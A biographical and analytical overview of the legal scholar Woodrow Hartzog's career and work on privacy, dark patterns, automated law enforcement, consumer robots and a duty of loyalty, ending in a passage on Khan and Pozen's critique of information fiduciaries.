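# Woodrow Hartzog: career and work on privacy, robots and AI

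## Education, legal practice and first writing on privacy, to 2011

Woodrow Hartzog is an American legal scholar who works on privacy, data protection, robots and artificial intelligence. He is the Andrew R. Randall Professor of Law at Boston University School of Law. He mainly argues that the law should govern how companies design technologies, instead of leaving users to protect themselves.

### From Samford to Chapel Hill

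Hartzog studied journalism and mass communication at Samford University in Alabama, graduating with a BA in 2000, and earned a JD, the American professional law degree, from Samford's law school, Cumberland, in 2002. He then earned an LLM, a master's degree in law, from George Washington University in 2004 and a PhD in mass communication from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2011. Northeastern University's page *Woodrow Hartzog* gives these dates.

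The jobs Hartzog held between his degrees are harder to date. Boston University School of Law's page *Woodrow Hartzog* lists private practice, a post as a trademark attorney at the US Patent and Trademark Office and a clerkship at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, but gives no years. According to the podcast host Jonah's notes to an April 2025 interview, *How I Lawyer #143*, Hartzog worked at the regional firm Burr and Forman before his LLM, and at the trademark office between the LLM and his doctorate. Combined with the degree dates, this order places his time at the firm between 2002 and 2004 and his trademark work after 2004. The clerkship remains undated, as EPIC's page *Woodrow Hartzog* also mentions it without a year. A reasonable guess is that he held it during his years in Washington, where EPIC has its office.

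The biographies also differ on smaller points. Jonah credits Hartzog with a joint JD/MBA, while Boston University and Northeastern list only the JD. The Cordell Institute's *Woodrow Hartzog, JD, LLM, PhD* gives the Boston title as Class of 1960 Scholar, and EPIC still lists Hartzog at Northeastern. Black (2026), in a profile Samford published that September, gives the title as the Randall chair, so the other two pages are probably out of date.

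Hartzog traces his interest in technology law to an undergraduate journalism class whose teacher admitted that "nobody knows what the law of the Internet's going to be". He then wrote about Napster, the music-sharing service, for the college newspaper, and feedback about copyright infringement pushed him further towards law school. He was at Cumberland on September 11, 2001, and said in Jonah's interview that the attacks and the USA Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, first made him think seriously about privacy. He told Black that he took such questions to the Cumberland faculty so often that they were "probably dreading hearing my footsteps".

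In the early 2000s Daniel Solove, the privacy law scholar who became Hartzog's mentor, warned him that "privacy attorney" was not yet a real career. In his *Foreword* (2024) to a symposium on privacy law, Hartzog recalls that there were only a few statutes at the time, and that the literature was so small that one person could plausibly keep up with most of it.

Teaching and writing drew Hartzog out of practice. David Shipley, a former professor at Samford, gave him a media law class to teach as an adjunct, which showed him that there was a job combining teaching with research. According to Jonah, Hartzog noticed while working at the trademark office that he was writing law review articles about privacy "for fun". His publication list at Boston University only loosely fits this account. His articles from 2004 and 2005 are about copyright, one on its misuse by owners and the other on the exemptions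 in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The list includes a first privacy piece from 2002, but the next ones date from 2009. He may have been writing about privacy before he published those later articles, or the recollection may simplify events a little.

Hartzog has also been affiliated with Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, a public interest programme on technology law and policy, since these years. Northeastern University's 2017 profile, *The evolving laws and rules around privacy, data security, and robots*, describes him as an affiliate scholar there since 2010. The position is not a Stanford faculty post. Stanford CIS's *Become an Affiliate* defines affiliate scholars as professors in law, computer science or a related field whom the Center selects for two years at a time. PhD candidates and postdoctoral researchers could join as affiliate junior scholars, and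 Hartzog evidently began as one, since he still signed with the junior title in 2011. He has the full title in Stanford CIS's *CIS Affiliates 2012-2014 Announced* (2012).

### Notice and consent, and Section 5

The United States has no general national privacy statute. Much of the law Hartzog encountered as a student relied instead on notice and consent, which lets a company collect data if it has told people and they have agreed. Typically, a company posts a privacy policy and treats visitors as having agreed to all of it if they click a button or just keep browsing.

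The main federal check on such companies is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. A company that promises in its privacy policy not to sell data, and then sells it, has deceived people. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A website that disables the browser's controls so that visitors cannot leave treats them unfairly, even if everything on the page is true.

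The difference between deception and unfairness matters for design because a company can escape many deception claims by promising very little, which leaves the FTC no broken promise to point to. An unfairness claim can address what a product does to people. In Hartzog's early articles, the agency appears mostly as a fallback for cases that users cannot win in court. He later studied its use of both powers at length with Solove.

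### Software, confidences and the privacy box

Hartzog's first listed publication came out in 2002, the year of the JD, and was about Magic Lantern, a program the FBI was developing. Encryption had defeated the bureau's existing tools. According to the MSNBC report *FBI software cracks encryption wall*, agents would plant a virus on a suspect's computer and record each keystroke to capture the keys to encrypted files. *Volume 20 (2001-2002), Issue 2* (2002) of the UIC John Marshall Journal of Information Technology & Privacy Law lists the piece as a comment by Neal Hartzog (Neal is a middle name). Its subtitle describes it as an analysis of the software's "possible treatment" by the law.

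Magic Lantern was still under development, so Hartzog could only reason from cases about related tools. In December 2001 a federal court in New Jersey had upheld the FBI's use of an earlier key logger against Nicodemo Scarfo, a bookmaker, and refused to suppress the evidence. Scarfo pleaded guilty in February 2002, ending a dispute that might have tested the software in court, as Nextgov reported in *FBI spyware avoids scrutiny* (2002). Hartzog's student article dealt with police spyware whose design determined how much privacy was left, and which the law had only begun to address, though it would be a stretch to find a theory of design in it.

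In 2009 Hartzog proposed software of his own in "The Privacy Box: A Software Proposal", published in the online journal *First Monday*. He returned to the idea in his 2018 book *Privacy's Blueprint*. According to a review of the book from the IAPP, the trade association for privacy professionals, people keep sensitive information in a separate repository, and anyone who wants to look inside must first accept stricter terms of confidentiality. This reverses the usual online contract, because the reader of the information takes on obligations to the person who disclosed it. In a companion article in the *Temple Law Review*, Hartzog looked to promissory estoppel for a legal basis. That doctrine lets a court enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, even without a full contract.

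For his dissertation, *Taken in context*, Hartzog analysed 132 cases in which American courts had to decide whether a person had taken on an implied duty of confidentiality. He sorted the courts' reasoning using a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who defines a privacy violation as a failure to respect the context in which someone disclosed information. Her four factors are the context, the nature of the information, the people involved and the terms of disclosure. All four mattered to the judges, but Hartzog found that the cases supported combining them into two, context and terms. He saw two considerations underlying these, how each party perceived the exchange and how unequal the parties were. Neither depends on a written agreement, so the approach is difficult for a company that wants its terms of use to settle everything.

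### "Website Design as Contract"

Hartzog's *Website Design as Contract* (2011) starts from the observation that courts almost always look to the terms of use and privacy policy to decide what a website promised its users, who almost never read them. One study he cites found that fewer than one in 1,000 online shoppers read the terms, while a Pew survey found that 71 per cent of social network users aged 18 to 29 had changed their privacy settings. Hartzog argued that if people rely on the settings, courts should be ready to treat them as part of the contract.

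Hartzog relied on the objective theory of contract, which American courts already apply. Under this theory, what matters is what a reasonable person would have understood from the other side's outward conduct, whatever either side privately meant. Courts use it to hold users to terms they have not read, because clicking "I agree" looks like agreement. Hartzog applied it to websites as well, since a padlock icon or a "private" wish list is also outward conduct, and a reasonable user may well take it as a commitment.

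His main example is Facebook. Its 2011 terms told users they could control how their content was shared "through your privacy and application settings", and made Facebook's licence to use that content subject to those settings. Suppose a user chooses "friends only" and uploads family photographs, and Facebook later shows them to strangers. A court that follows the usual approach looks to the privacy policy and may well ask whether the user ever read it. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota rejected claims against Northwest Airlines partly because the passengers had not read its policy. On Hartzog's reading, the user can bring a claim without having read the policy. The setting itself was an offer to keep the photographs within a circle of friends, and the user accepted by choosing it. If a court won't call that a contract, the user can rely on promissory estoppel instead, because the setting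 induced the upload.

The step about reliance has some support. Hartzog cites work by Fred Stutzman, Robert Capra and Jamila Thompson, who found that people who used privacy settings disclosed more than people who did not. This is consistent with settings making people feel safe, although people who share a lot also have more reason to look for the settings. He also cites a class action for breach of contract against Classmates.com, a social network for former schoolmates, in which users alleged that the company had changed their settings and exposed private profiles to attract business. The complaint is good evidence that users treat settings as promises, but it does not show whether judges would agree.

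Hartzog also argued that interface design could invalidate an agreement. Under the doctrine of procedural unconscionability, courts may refuse to enforce a term because of how one party obtained the other's assent, for instance by hiding the term. Hartzog wanted judges to examine the whole interface as well as the text of the terms. He borrowed a list of eleven techniques, including coercion, confusion, distraction and obfuscation, from Gregory Conti and Edward Sobiesk, who researched what they called malicious interfaces. Most people now use the term "dark patterns" for such designs, which steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. If an interface used none of these techniques, courts would presume that consent was valid, though the user could rebut that presumption. Several malicious features, or a single serious one, would create a strong presumption that consent was invalid.

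This had some support in existing law. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that users could have seen only by scrolling down to the next screen. Hartzog's remaining proposal, that judges who weigh online terms as evidence in privacy disputes should look at the "operational reality" between the parties, rested on weaker precedent. The phrase comes from a case about police officers' text messages. The department's written policy denied the officers any privacy, but their superiors had told them that nobody would audit the messages if they paid for going over the limit. The appeals court sided with the officers. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2010 without much discussion of operational reality, so the idea survived but had little authority behind it.

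Hartzog himself listed several weaknesses. Users may never learn that a website has broken the agreement, and courts rarely award damages for such harms, though the FTC could step in as it does when companies break their own privacy policies. Users also misread settings. In one study, every participant had shared something unintentionally. Hartzog took this as further proof that settings mislead people into relying on them. Such misreadings also make a judge's task harder, because the judge must decide, feature by feature, what users could reasonably expect.

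The most damaging problem is that a company can opt out by deleting the references to privacy settings from its terms and announcing that no icon or button amounts to a promise. Hartzog replied that such a disclaimer would at least clarify a vague position. But by his own account nobody reads the fine print, so a disclaimer there would not help the people who need it. It would have to appear next to the button, and contract law as he described it gives a company little reason to put it there.

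Judges have since come to look closely at interfaces when deciding whether a site's written terms bind its users. The Boston Bar Association's *Look Before You Click* describes cases in which a site tells users that signing in means accepting its terms. Whether the terms bind them depends on how clearly the screen conveys this. Such rulings follow *Specht* and do not treat a privacy setting as a term in its own right.

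The article also shows that Hartzog still had considerable faith in agreements between users and websites. He called consent to the use of personal information through standard terms a legal fiction, but his solution was a larger number of smaller agreements, each covering a particular piece of information. In an April 2011 summary for Stanford's Center, he counted choosing settings, removing tags from photographs and deleting information as "part of the negotiation". By the time of the 2017 Northeastern profile, he was complaining that the law relied mainly on "user control" to legitimise data collection, and was asking lawmakers to regulate design itself.

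## Cumberland School of Law, 2011 to 2017: obscurity, the FTC and robots

After his doctorate, Hartzog returned to Cumberland to teach. *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement*, the notice for his talk at Notre Dame, lists him as an assistant professor, and by 2015 he was an associate professor. The notice lists his subjects as privacy, contracts, human-computer interaction and robotics, of which only robotics was new.

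### Obscurity

"Website Design as Contract" offered some protection to people who had chosen a privacy setting. But much of what people put online has no setting or promise attached, and courts tended to treat anything a stranger could reach as public. In "The Case for Online Obscurity" (2013), Hartzog and Fred Stutzman, whose research on privacy settings Hartzog had cited in 2011, argued that such information is often protected anyway by what they called obscurity, meaning that hardly anyone will find it or make sense of it.

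Hartzog and Stutzman named four factors that expose information online: search engines can find it, no password or other barrier blocks access to it, it identifies the person concerned, and an outsider can understand it. Information is obscure if at least one of these factors is missing, and more obscure if several are missing.

Suppose a man writes a blog about his treatment for depression. He uses a pseudonym, blocks search engines and refers to his doctors and friends by nicknames, but he sets no password, so anyone with the address can read it. On Hartzog and Stutzman's view, the blog lacks three of the four factors and he relies on that for privacy, whereas the usual view is that the blog is public and he has no privacy to lose. If a colleague posts the link next to his real name, he loses most of his protection even though the text is unchanged.

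The two authors wanted courts to use obscurity as a middle course. A judge could order a website to make a page harder to find rather than delete it. People could also take on a duty to keep information roughly as obscure as it was when they received it. Under that duty, the colleague could mention the blog to a friend but not post it under the writer's name. Hartzog's earlier privacy box also put obligations on the reader.

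In 2013, Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger introduced the idea of obscurity to general readers in *The Atlantic*. They were responding to Graph Search, a Facebook tool that let people search across what others had shared, which made old posts much easier to find. Hartzog's contract theory could not address this harm, because Facebook appeared to be respecting everyone's privacy settings, and a user who relied on those settings as a promise would have had nothing to complain about.

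Obscurity is easier to describe than to turn into a legal rule. It depends on how much effort a search takes, so every improvement in search reduces it a little, even if no one breaks a promise. A judge would have to decide at what point a better search tool becomes a legal wrong. The four factors help to compare two situations, but they don't identify that point.

### FTC settlements as a body of law

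In 2011, Hartzog had treated the FTC mostly as a fallback. He and Solove gave it a much larger role in "The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy" (2014). Judges build common law case by case, with each decision guiding the next. Solove and Hartzog argued that the FTC's privacy cases had come to work in much the same way, even though almost none had ended in a judgment.

The FTC first files a complaint describing a practice it considers unfair or deceptive. The company nearly always settles, and the FTC publishes the papers. Privacy lawyers then read them to work out what their own clients must avoid. Hartzog (2015) restated the argument in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, writing that the agency stays consistent with its earlier complaints and that practitioners give them the weight of precedent.

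The FTC's data security complaints show how much detail can accumulate. The agency asks only for "reasonable" security, but it had filed more than fifty of these complaints in about fifteen years. Hartzog cites an analysis by Kristina Rozan, who inferred 72 expected practices from the complaints and found 66 of them in a single government security standard. The complaints evidently had definite content, but a company had to infer much of it.

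The main objection is that settlements are not precedents. No judge has tested the FTC's reading of the law, a company may settle simply because fighting would cost more, and the agreement binds only that company. Justin Hurwitz, another law professor, disagreed with Solove and Hartzog in a reply titled "Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law". They had conceded that the analogy has limits, and their claim was about how the settlements function. The claim is persuasive as an account of what privacy lawyers do, but it does less to show that the FTC may fairly hold a company to a pattern of agreements it never signed.

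Wyndham, a hotel group, challenged the FTC's authority over data security, and in August 2015 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency. But the judges agreed with Wyndham that the settlement orders were of little use for learning what the law specifically required, and thought the complaints more helpful. The court did not directly decide whether the settlements amounted to a common law, as Solove and Hartzog had argued, and its reasoning supported them only in part.

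### The speeding-ticket experiment

Hartzog came to robots through collaborators at West Point, the US military academy. He already knew the work of Gregory Conti, whose list of malicious interface techniques he had borrowed in 2011. Conti and Lisa Shay taught computer science there, and John Nelson taught English and philosophy. Hartzog, these three and Dominic Larkin wrote "Confronting Automated Law Enforcement" for We Robot, a new conference on law and robotics, as Froomkin noted in *We Robot News (3/26/12)* (2012). The paper discussed the dangers of letting computers detect and punish offences. For example, the law sometimes excuses a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital, but a sensor that measures only speed cannot detect the reason for speeding.

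For the following year's conference, at Stanford, the group wrote "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", a test of how hard it would be to turn a simple law into code. The researchers took speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and compiled the speed limits along the route by hand. They gave both sets of data to 52 programmers, all third-year computer science students at West Point. Each student worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that found violations and issued mock tickets.

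Three groups of students received different instructions, which Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes from the paper. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and heard a spoken briefing on it. The quotation is garbled where it describes the third group. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) contrasts coding the letter of the law with coding its intent, which would tolerate minor infractions, so the third group was probably asked to code the intent.

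For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post about the study on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in the hour. At most two police cars were on that route on a given day. Students who had coded the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. The reviewed specification reduced the differences between programs but did not remove them.

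Much of the variation came from how programmers counted offences, a question traffic officers don't face because a radar gun takes one reading as a car passes. The Prius produced a continuous stream of readings. If the car stays over the limit for two minutes, a programmer must decide whether that is one offence or one for each reading, and whether a longer period is a worse offence. The programmer must also choose how far over the limit to allow, which for police is commonly five to ten miles per hour. On hilly stretches the Prius exceeded the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it, so a program with no tolerance would punish a driver who was trying to comply.

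Practical Ethics separates two complaints about such a program: it may get facts wrong, or it may get them right but lack the discretion people want. The Prius on the hill really was speeding, so better sensors would not help. The students seem to have had the second complaint. When the researchers asked afterwards whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. Robohub reports that the one who agreed did so on condition that she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

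The experiment used students with no legal training from one academy, a single car and a single commute, and nobody compared the programs' tickets with those that officers would have written on the same road. A city or its contractor would presumably have lawyers, a testing period and complaints from motorists, so a system that issued a ticket for every sensor reading would probably not last long. The study is therefore weak evidence about what a working system would do, but much better evidence that programmers make important decisions even when told something as plain as "enforce the speed limit". Hartzog and his co-authors recommended a body to set standards for automated enforcement, and code that outsiders could inspect. They also warned against leaving the coding of law to contractors.

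### Keeping some inefficiency

The 2015 article turned these findings into a rule for governments. Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. For example, a red-light camera photographs the car, software looks up the plate, and a machine prints and posts the fine. They argue that if an agency automates one of these stages, it should deliberately keep a proportionate amount of inefficiency and indeterminacy in the others. An outcome is indeterminate, in their sense, if it does not follow mechanically from the input, usually because a person can still decide otherwise.

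They describe three sources of useful friction. People can review what the machine flags. Citizens can use countermeasures, such as masks against cameras, and lawmakers can leave them legal. Rules can also limit a technology's use, as when police must get authorisation before they tap a phone or attach a tracker to a car.

Their main argument is that legislators wrote most existing laws assuming that enforcement would take time and money, so police would pursue only some violations and use judgment about those. If enforcement becomes nearly free, the same words produce a much harsher law that nobody voted for. Hartzog and his co-authors add that designers must decide every case in advance but cannot foresee them all. A robotic car might slide through a stop sign on snow and record that it had stopped, because its wheels were no longer turning. Drawing on Thoreau, they also argue that societies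 sometimes improve because people break unjust laws, and that perfect enforcement would prevent this. At Stanford in 2013, Hartzog had called perfect prevention an even bigger problem than perfect enforcement.

The argument has much in common with Hartzog's work on obscurity. The article cites the law professor Harry Surden, who observed that the difficulty of gathering and analysing information has long protected people's anonymity. In both cases Hartzog noticed a protection that existed only because something was hard to do, and wanted the law to preserve that protection once machines made it easy.

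Two American cities illustrate the rule. In Modesto, California, police officer Steve Silva spent a few hours each day checking about 40 cars flagged by a commercial camera system, and rejected roughly 20 per cent of the cases, often because he couldn't identify the driver. Iowa City drafted an ordinance that prohibited automated traffic enforcement unless an officer was at the scene, saw the violation and issued the ticket in person. That rule removed most of the reason for having cameras, while Modesto's review left them useful. The article counts both as successes because it has no measure of how much inefficiency is "proportionate".

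A more serious difficulty is that human discretion can be unjust. Hartzog and his colleagues quote Elizabeth Joh, a law professor who writes on policing, on the harm done when officers single out drivers by race. Joh also points out that police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes, which automated tickets would make much harder. Hartzog and his colleagues accept that removing discretion has advantages "in certain areas or in certain ways", but they do not say which. Their theory needs to address this problem, because an officer who is free to let one driver off with a warning is also free to stop another for no good reason.

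Human review may also accomplish less than they hope. They cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when one suspects a malfunction. Silva's rejections suggest that a careful reviewer can resist it. But cities may not always want careful reviewers, because fines bring in money. Philadelphia collected $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013.

### "Unfair and Deceptive Robots"

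Hartzog's other work on robots dealt with consumers rather than government. Tech Policy Lab's *WeRobot 2015 Panel 6* (2015) records him presenting "Unfair and Deceptive Robots" at We Robot in 2015, with Ryan Calo, a leading scholar of robot law, as discussant. Hartzog argued that the FTC should take the lead in protecting people who buy and use robots, and that its power over unfair and deceptive practices was already broad enough.

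Hartzog sorts the dangers into five kinds, with deliberately silly names:

- "Scambots and decepticons" mislead people. A company may speed up a promotional video to make its robot look faster, or hide a human operator behind a machine that seems to act alone. Researchers call the second trick a Wizard-of-Oz setup.
- "Spybots" collect information, sometimes through charm. Boxie, a small robot from MIT, was cute enough to coax personal stories out of strangers, though it did ask permission to film.
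- "Nudgebots" exploit attachment or habit to change what people do.
- "Autobots" make consequential decisions by means of algorithms that consumers cannot see.
- "Cyborgs" are people with devices in their bodies, such as pacemakers that an attacker might reach over a wireless connection.

His best-known example is a nudgebot. Hartzog's family had a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner that they named Rocco. He imagines a later model with a face and a voice that tells jokes for years, then begins to cough and says it will die unless "Daddy" buys a software upgrade. Nothing it says has to be a false statement about the product, so a rule against lying would not cover much of what is wrong with the sales pitch. Hartzog admits that nudgebots are the murkiest area for the FTC.

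He then argues that safe consumer robots depend on three things the agency already knew how to regulate. The first is communication. The FTC had long pursued rigged demonstrations, including a Volvo advertisement in which a monster truck crushed every car except a Volvo with a secretly reinforced frame. It also had detailed standards for disclosures, which must be prominent, clearly worded, well placed and close to the claim they qualify. A robot could give a warning when it is needed, by speaking or raising a palm.

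The second is design. In its case against Frostwire, a file-sharing company, the FTC objected to default settings that made users untick a box for each file they wanted to keep private. It had also acted against companies whose products helped others do harm, such as spyware sellers. The third is organisational procedure. The agency brought a complaint over TRENDnet's security after strangers broke into the company's internet-connected baby monitors, which Hartzog saw as an intermediate case between websites and robots. In other cases, FTC settlements required companies to assess privacy risks and put an employee in charge of them.

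Unfairness law fits emotional harm less well, because under the FTC's own policy, emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Rocco's plea might still qualify, because it pressures people into spending money, and a small loss can count if enough people suffer it. A robot that only leaves a child distressed would be a harder case. Hartzog found some encouragement in a footnote by the trial judge in the Wyndham case. She was not convinced that the law excludes non-monetary harm, but she did not have to decide the point.

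Hartzog considered the FTC's gradual method a strength. The agency had regulated the early internet lightly and became stricter as the industry matured. It filed only ten to fifteen privacy complaints a year, mostly about flagrant conduct, and often looked to industry standards, which change faster than statutes. For truly new problems, he recommended that the agency try public events, reports and disclosure requirements before outright bans. This would leave companies room to experiment while consumers learned what robots could do.

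The internet is an awkward model for Hartzog because the FTC's early restraint there helped to entrench notice and consent. He had been criticising that approach for years, and in this same article he says that such regimes "have been asked to do more than they are capable of." A preference for disclosure risks the same result with a machine that people grow fond of. He does say that companies should not escape the ordinary rules because their products are new, so the light touch covers only unfamiliar cases, such as Rocco.

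Margot Kaminski, a law professor whom Hartzog thanks in the article, reviewed it for Jotwell, an online journal in which scholars recommend recent work. She called it "clever and extremely useful" as a guide to what the FTC could do, but thought its picture of the agency "a little too rosy". Critics considered the settlement process arbitrary, and free-speech law was becoming more restrictive of compelled disclosures.

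Kaminski's larger criticism was that Hartzog's question had determined his answer. He had asked which agency was best placed to handle consumer protection, which led him to the consumer protection agency, the FTC. Someone who asked about injuries or intellectual property would have picked another. She also noted that a robot can often harm people other than its owner, and that the FTC protects consumers but not visitors to their homes. She argued that regulating robots would take many agencies, and that naming one as the best might discourage them from cooperating.

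Hartzog had partly anticipated this. In the article, he lists other regulators with a stake, including the aviation authority for drones and the Food and Drug Administration for implants, and writes that the FTC "should not seek to go it alone". He also welcomes Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission to advise the other agencies. The disagreement about cooperation is therefore small and concerns only whether it would help to have one agency lead.

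Her point about visitors is harder to answer, though some of Hartzog's cases partly answer it. The FTC sued CyberSpy, which sold spyware and showed customers how to install it on other people's computers. The victims were not the buyers, so the agency can evidently protect bystanders from a company whose product is made for spying on them. But Hartzog concedes that the FTC cannot regulate consumers who harm one another outside commerce, so a guest whom a host records with an ordinary household robot would probably have to seek a remedy elsewhere.

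### Claims made for social robots

In 2015 Hartzog had to argue largely from hypotheticals and prototypes. Ten years later, after he had moved to Boston, he helped to study social robots already on sale, which are consumer devices that promise conversation, emotional expression and artificial intelligence. Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) presented the study, *Promises, Promises*, at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. It examined what manufacturers claimed and whether the products lived up to it, both before and during use, and also considered consumers' views.

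Gunawan and colleagues found that the robots varied widely in how, and how much, they communicated their intelligent features and the supposed benefits. Consumers' frustrations and their perceptions of the robots' performance and abilities also varied widely. This gives some support to Hartzog's earlier worry that buyers are easier to mislead because they do not have settled expectations of robots. However, this variation does not prove deception, and the FTC would still have to prove its case against each company claim by claim.

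## Northeastern University, 2017 to 2022: design, trust and facial recognition

Northeastern University in Boston hired Hartzog in autumn 2017 for a joint post in the law school and the college of computer science. He had already written with computer scientists at West Point, but his new colleagues included researchers who mainly tested apps and websites. With them he could measure the manipulative designs he had been writing about since 2011.

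### Counting dark patterns

In *A Comparative Study of Dark Patterns Across Mobile and Web Modalities*, Gunawan, Pradeep and colleagues (2021) examined whether companies steer people differently on different devices. The team included Hartzog and the computer scientists David Choffnes and Christo Wilson. They chose 105 popular services, including Facebook, Spotify and Duolingo, that people could use as an Android app, in a phone's browser and in a desktop browser.

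Johanna Gunawan spent five or six minutes in each version, posing as a new user called Jamie Doe. Gunawan used the service, opened an account, looked for the privacy settings and tried to delete the account. Afterwards Gunawan checked the screen recordings against a list of 50 dark patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes and accounts with no delete option.

Every service had at least one dark pattern, and a typical version had seven or eight. The team recorded 2,320 instances, 834 of them in apps, 756 in phone browsers and 730 in desktop browsers. The differences between these totals could be due to chance. The versions differed more clearly in which patterns they used. A service's two browser versions typically shared 80 per cent of their patterns, while its app and website shared only half, so a regulator who inspected only the website would miss many of the patterns in the app.

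The counts depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second researcher independently labelled 31 of the services and agreed with Gunawan on 90 per cent of the labels, but mostly about patterns that were absent. For patterns that were present, agreement was 61 per cent. Some items on the list are also ordinary business practice, such as charging people to avoid advertisements, so the finding that every service had at least one pattern is less damning than it sounds. On the other hand, the study probably missed patterns that appear only after weeks of use, and it left out services that require a credit card before a free trial.

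If two trained observers disagree this often, a court would struggle to enforce a general ban on dark patterns. The team wrote in a footnote that proposals to regulate them "may be a bit premature", since nobody had settled the definition. Even so, the FTC posted Gunawan and colleagues' paper among the materials for PrivacyCon 2022, its research conference.

### *Privacy's Blueprint*

Hartzog had set out the theory behind this work in his first book, *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018). He argued against the common view that design rules are heavy-handed and hold back new technology, so the law should deal with harm only after a product causes it. Solove summarised that view on his blog, TeachPrivacy.

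Hartzog argues that no design is neutral. Every product has affordances, uses that its design makes possible or encourages, and somebody chose them. Design influences people partly through signals, such as the padlock icons he had written about in 2011. It also changes how much effort an act takes, so people will use a one-tap share button far more than a privacy setting four menus down. If the law ignores design, companies make these choices alone, and many earn more when people disclose more.

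He also rejects the usual remedy of giving users more control. One clear privacy setting may help, but someone with dozens of apps and hundreds of online accounts cannot manage the settings for all of them. Each company also decides which choices to offer. "We will be worn down by design, our consent is pre-ordained," he said on The Privacy Advisor Podcast.

In *Privacy's Blueprint*, Hartzog argues that the law should protect trust, obscurity and autonomy. Trust lets people deal with companies safely, obscurity protects them where trust is absent or has broken down, and autonomy helps them maintain both. He wants lawmakers to limit deceptive design, which misleads people; abusive design, which exploits their limited attention or willpower; and dangerous design, which exposes them to harm. He sorts the legal tools by strength, from soft measures such as guidance and education to bans. The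 publisher's description mentions mandatory encryption and a prohibition on malicious interfaces.

Hartzog used Snapchat as an example in an early talk on the book, according to *A design blueprint for privacy* from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner. A photograph sent on the app vanishes a few seconds after the recipient opens it. The timer suggests that it is safe to send something intimate. It also makes the picture harder to keep, which gives the sender some obscurity. But recipients could take a screenshot or save the picture with another company's app, and in 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about this.

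The FTC could rely on Snapchat's explicit statements. Hartzog would let a court or regulator treat the timer itself as a promise, an idea he calls promissory design and first developed in "Website Design as Contract". His approach would not require a ban on the timer, since it does protect people to some extent. The company would have to make the timer work better or stop overstating what it does.

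Wenlong Li (2020) reviewed the book in the journal *SCRIPTed* and recommended it as original and well written, but doubted its central claim that privacy law ignores design. Hartzog says he means modern privacy law across the world, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) expressly requires data protection by design. Li is right about Europe, so the claim is more accurate as a criticism of American law. Li also found that Hartzog had borrowed his limits on design from consumer protection and product safety without fully explaining how they serve trust, obscurity and autonomy. For example, a rule against dangerous products may prevent injuries without protecting privacy.

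### From trust to a duty of loyalty

Hartzog worked on the first of these values with Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis. In articles from 2016 and 2017, they argued that privacy law should make it safe for people to trust companies with their information. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. They then wrote about what companies owe the people who trust them.

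In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Richards and Hartzog proposed requiring a company to act in the best interests of people who entrust it with their data and online experiences, to the extent that they have exposed themselves to it. Above all, the company could not design products or process data in ways that conflict with those interests. The duty would apply when a company invites trust, people make themselves vulnerable by relying on it, and the company controls what they see and what happens to their data. The strictest version would bind the most powerful companies, such as Google, Amazon and the large social networks.

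Richards and Hartzog object to notice and consent because there are too many choices for anyone to make well, companies design those choices to get people to agree, and individuals give up privacy that also matters to society. A duty of loyalty would apply whatever the user clicked, and users could not waive it by contract. Lawmakers could also presume certain practices are disloyal, so that the company would have to prove they were fair.

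Richards and Hartzog use the example of a dating app to show where a duty of loyalty ends. The company would have to consider users' well-being in the choices they make on the app, the relationships they hope to form and the data it collects, but it would have no duty to make sure they brush their teeth. The company might notice that subscribers cancel after finding a partner, and start showing them their best matches less often. If its terms of use say that business factors affect the ranking, users have technically consented. Under a duty of loyalty, this would still be a clear conflict of interest, and the clause would not protect the company.

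The duty gives less guidance if the app is just fun to use. Some people want a partner and others mostly want entertainment, and a company cannot serve their "best interests" without deciding which matters more. Richards and Hartzog accept that every duty of loyalty is somewhat paternalistic. A trustee may refuse to buy a teenager a sports car and pay for an education instead, but adults who enjoy an app may not think they need a trustee.

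The duty could also make it easier to sue. In 2011 Hartzog had conceded that courts rarely award damages for privacy harms, and federal courts now require a concrete injury before they will hear a case. Richards and Hartzog point out that English and American courts have treated disloyalty as an injury in itself for centuries. They expect this to satisfy the requirement, though no court had yet ruled on a duty of this kind.

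### The objection from Khan and Pozen

The law professor Jack Balkin had already proposed treating platforms as "information fiduciaries", with duties to users like those that doctors and lawyers owe. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, who teaches law at Columbia, warned in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that this approach would encourage complacency about the platforms' power.

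In their summary for a blog symposium, Khan and Pozen point out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. The company has little reason to put users first as long as only advertisers pay. Doing so would mean dismantling its advertising model, a step Balkin had ruled out. Khan and Pozen trace much of the harm to that model combined with market dominance, and fear that a fiduciary law would displace the reforms that could change either.

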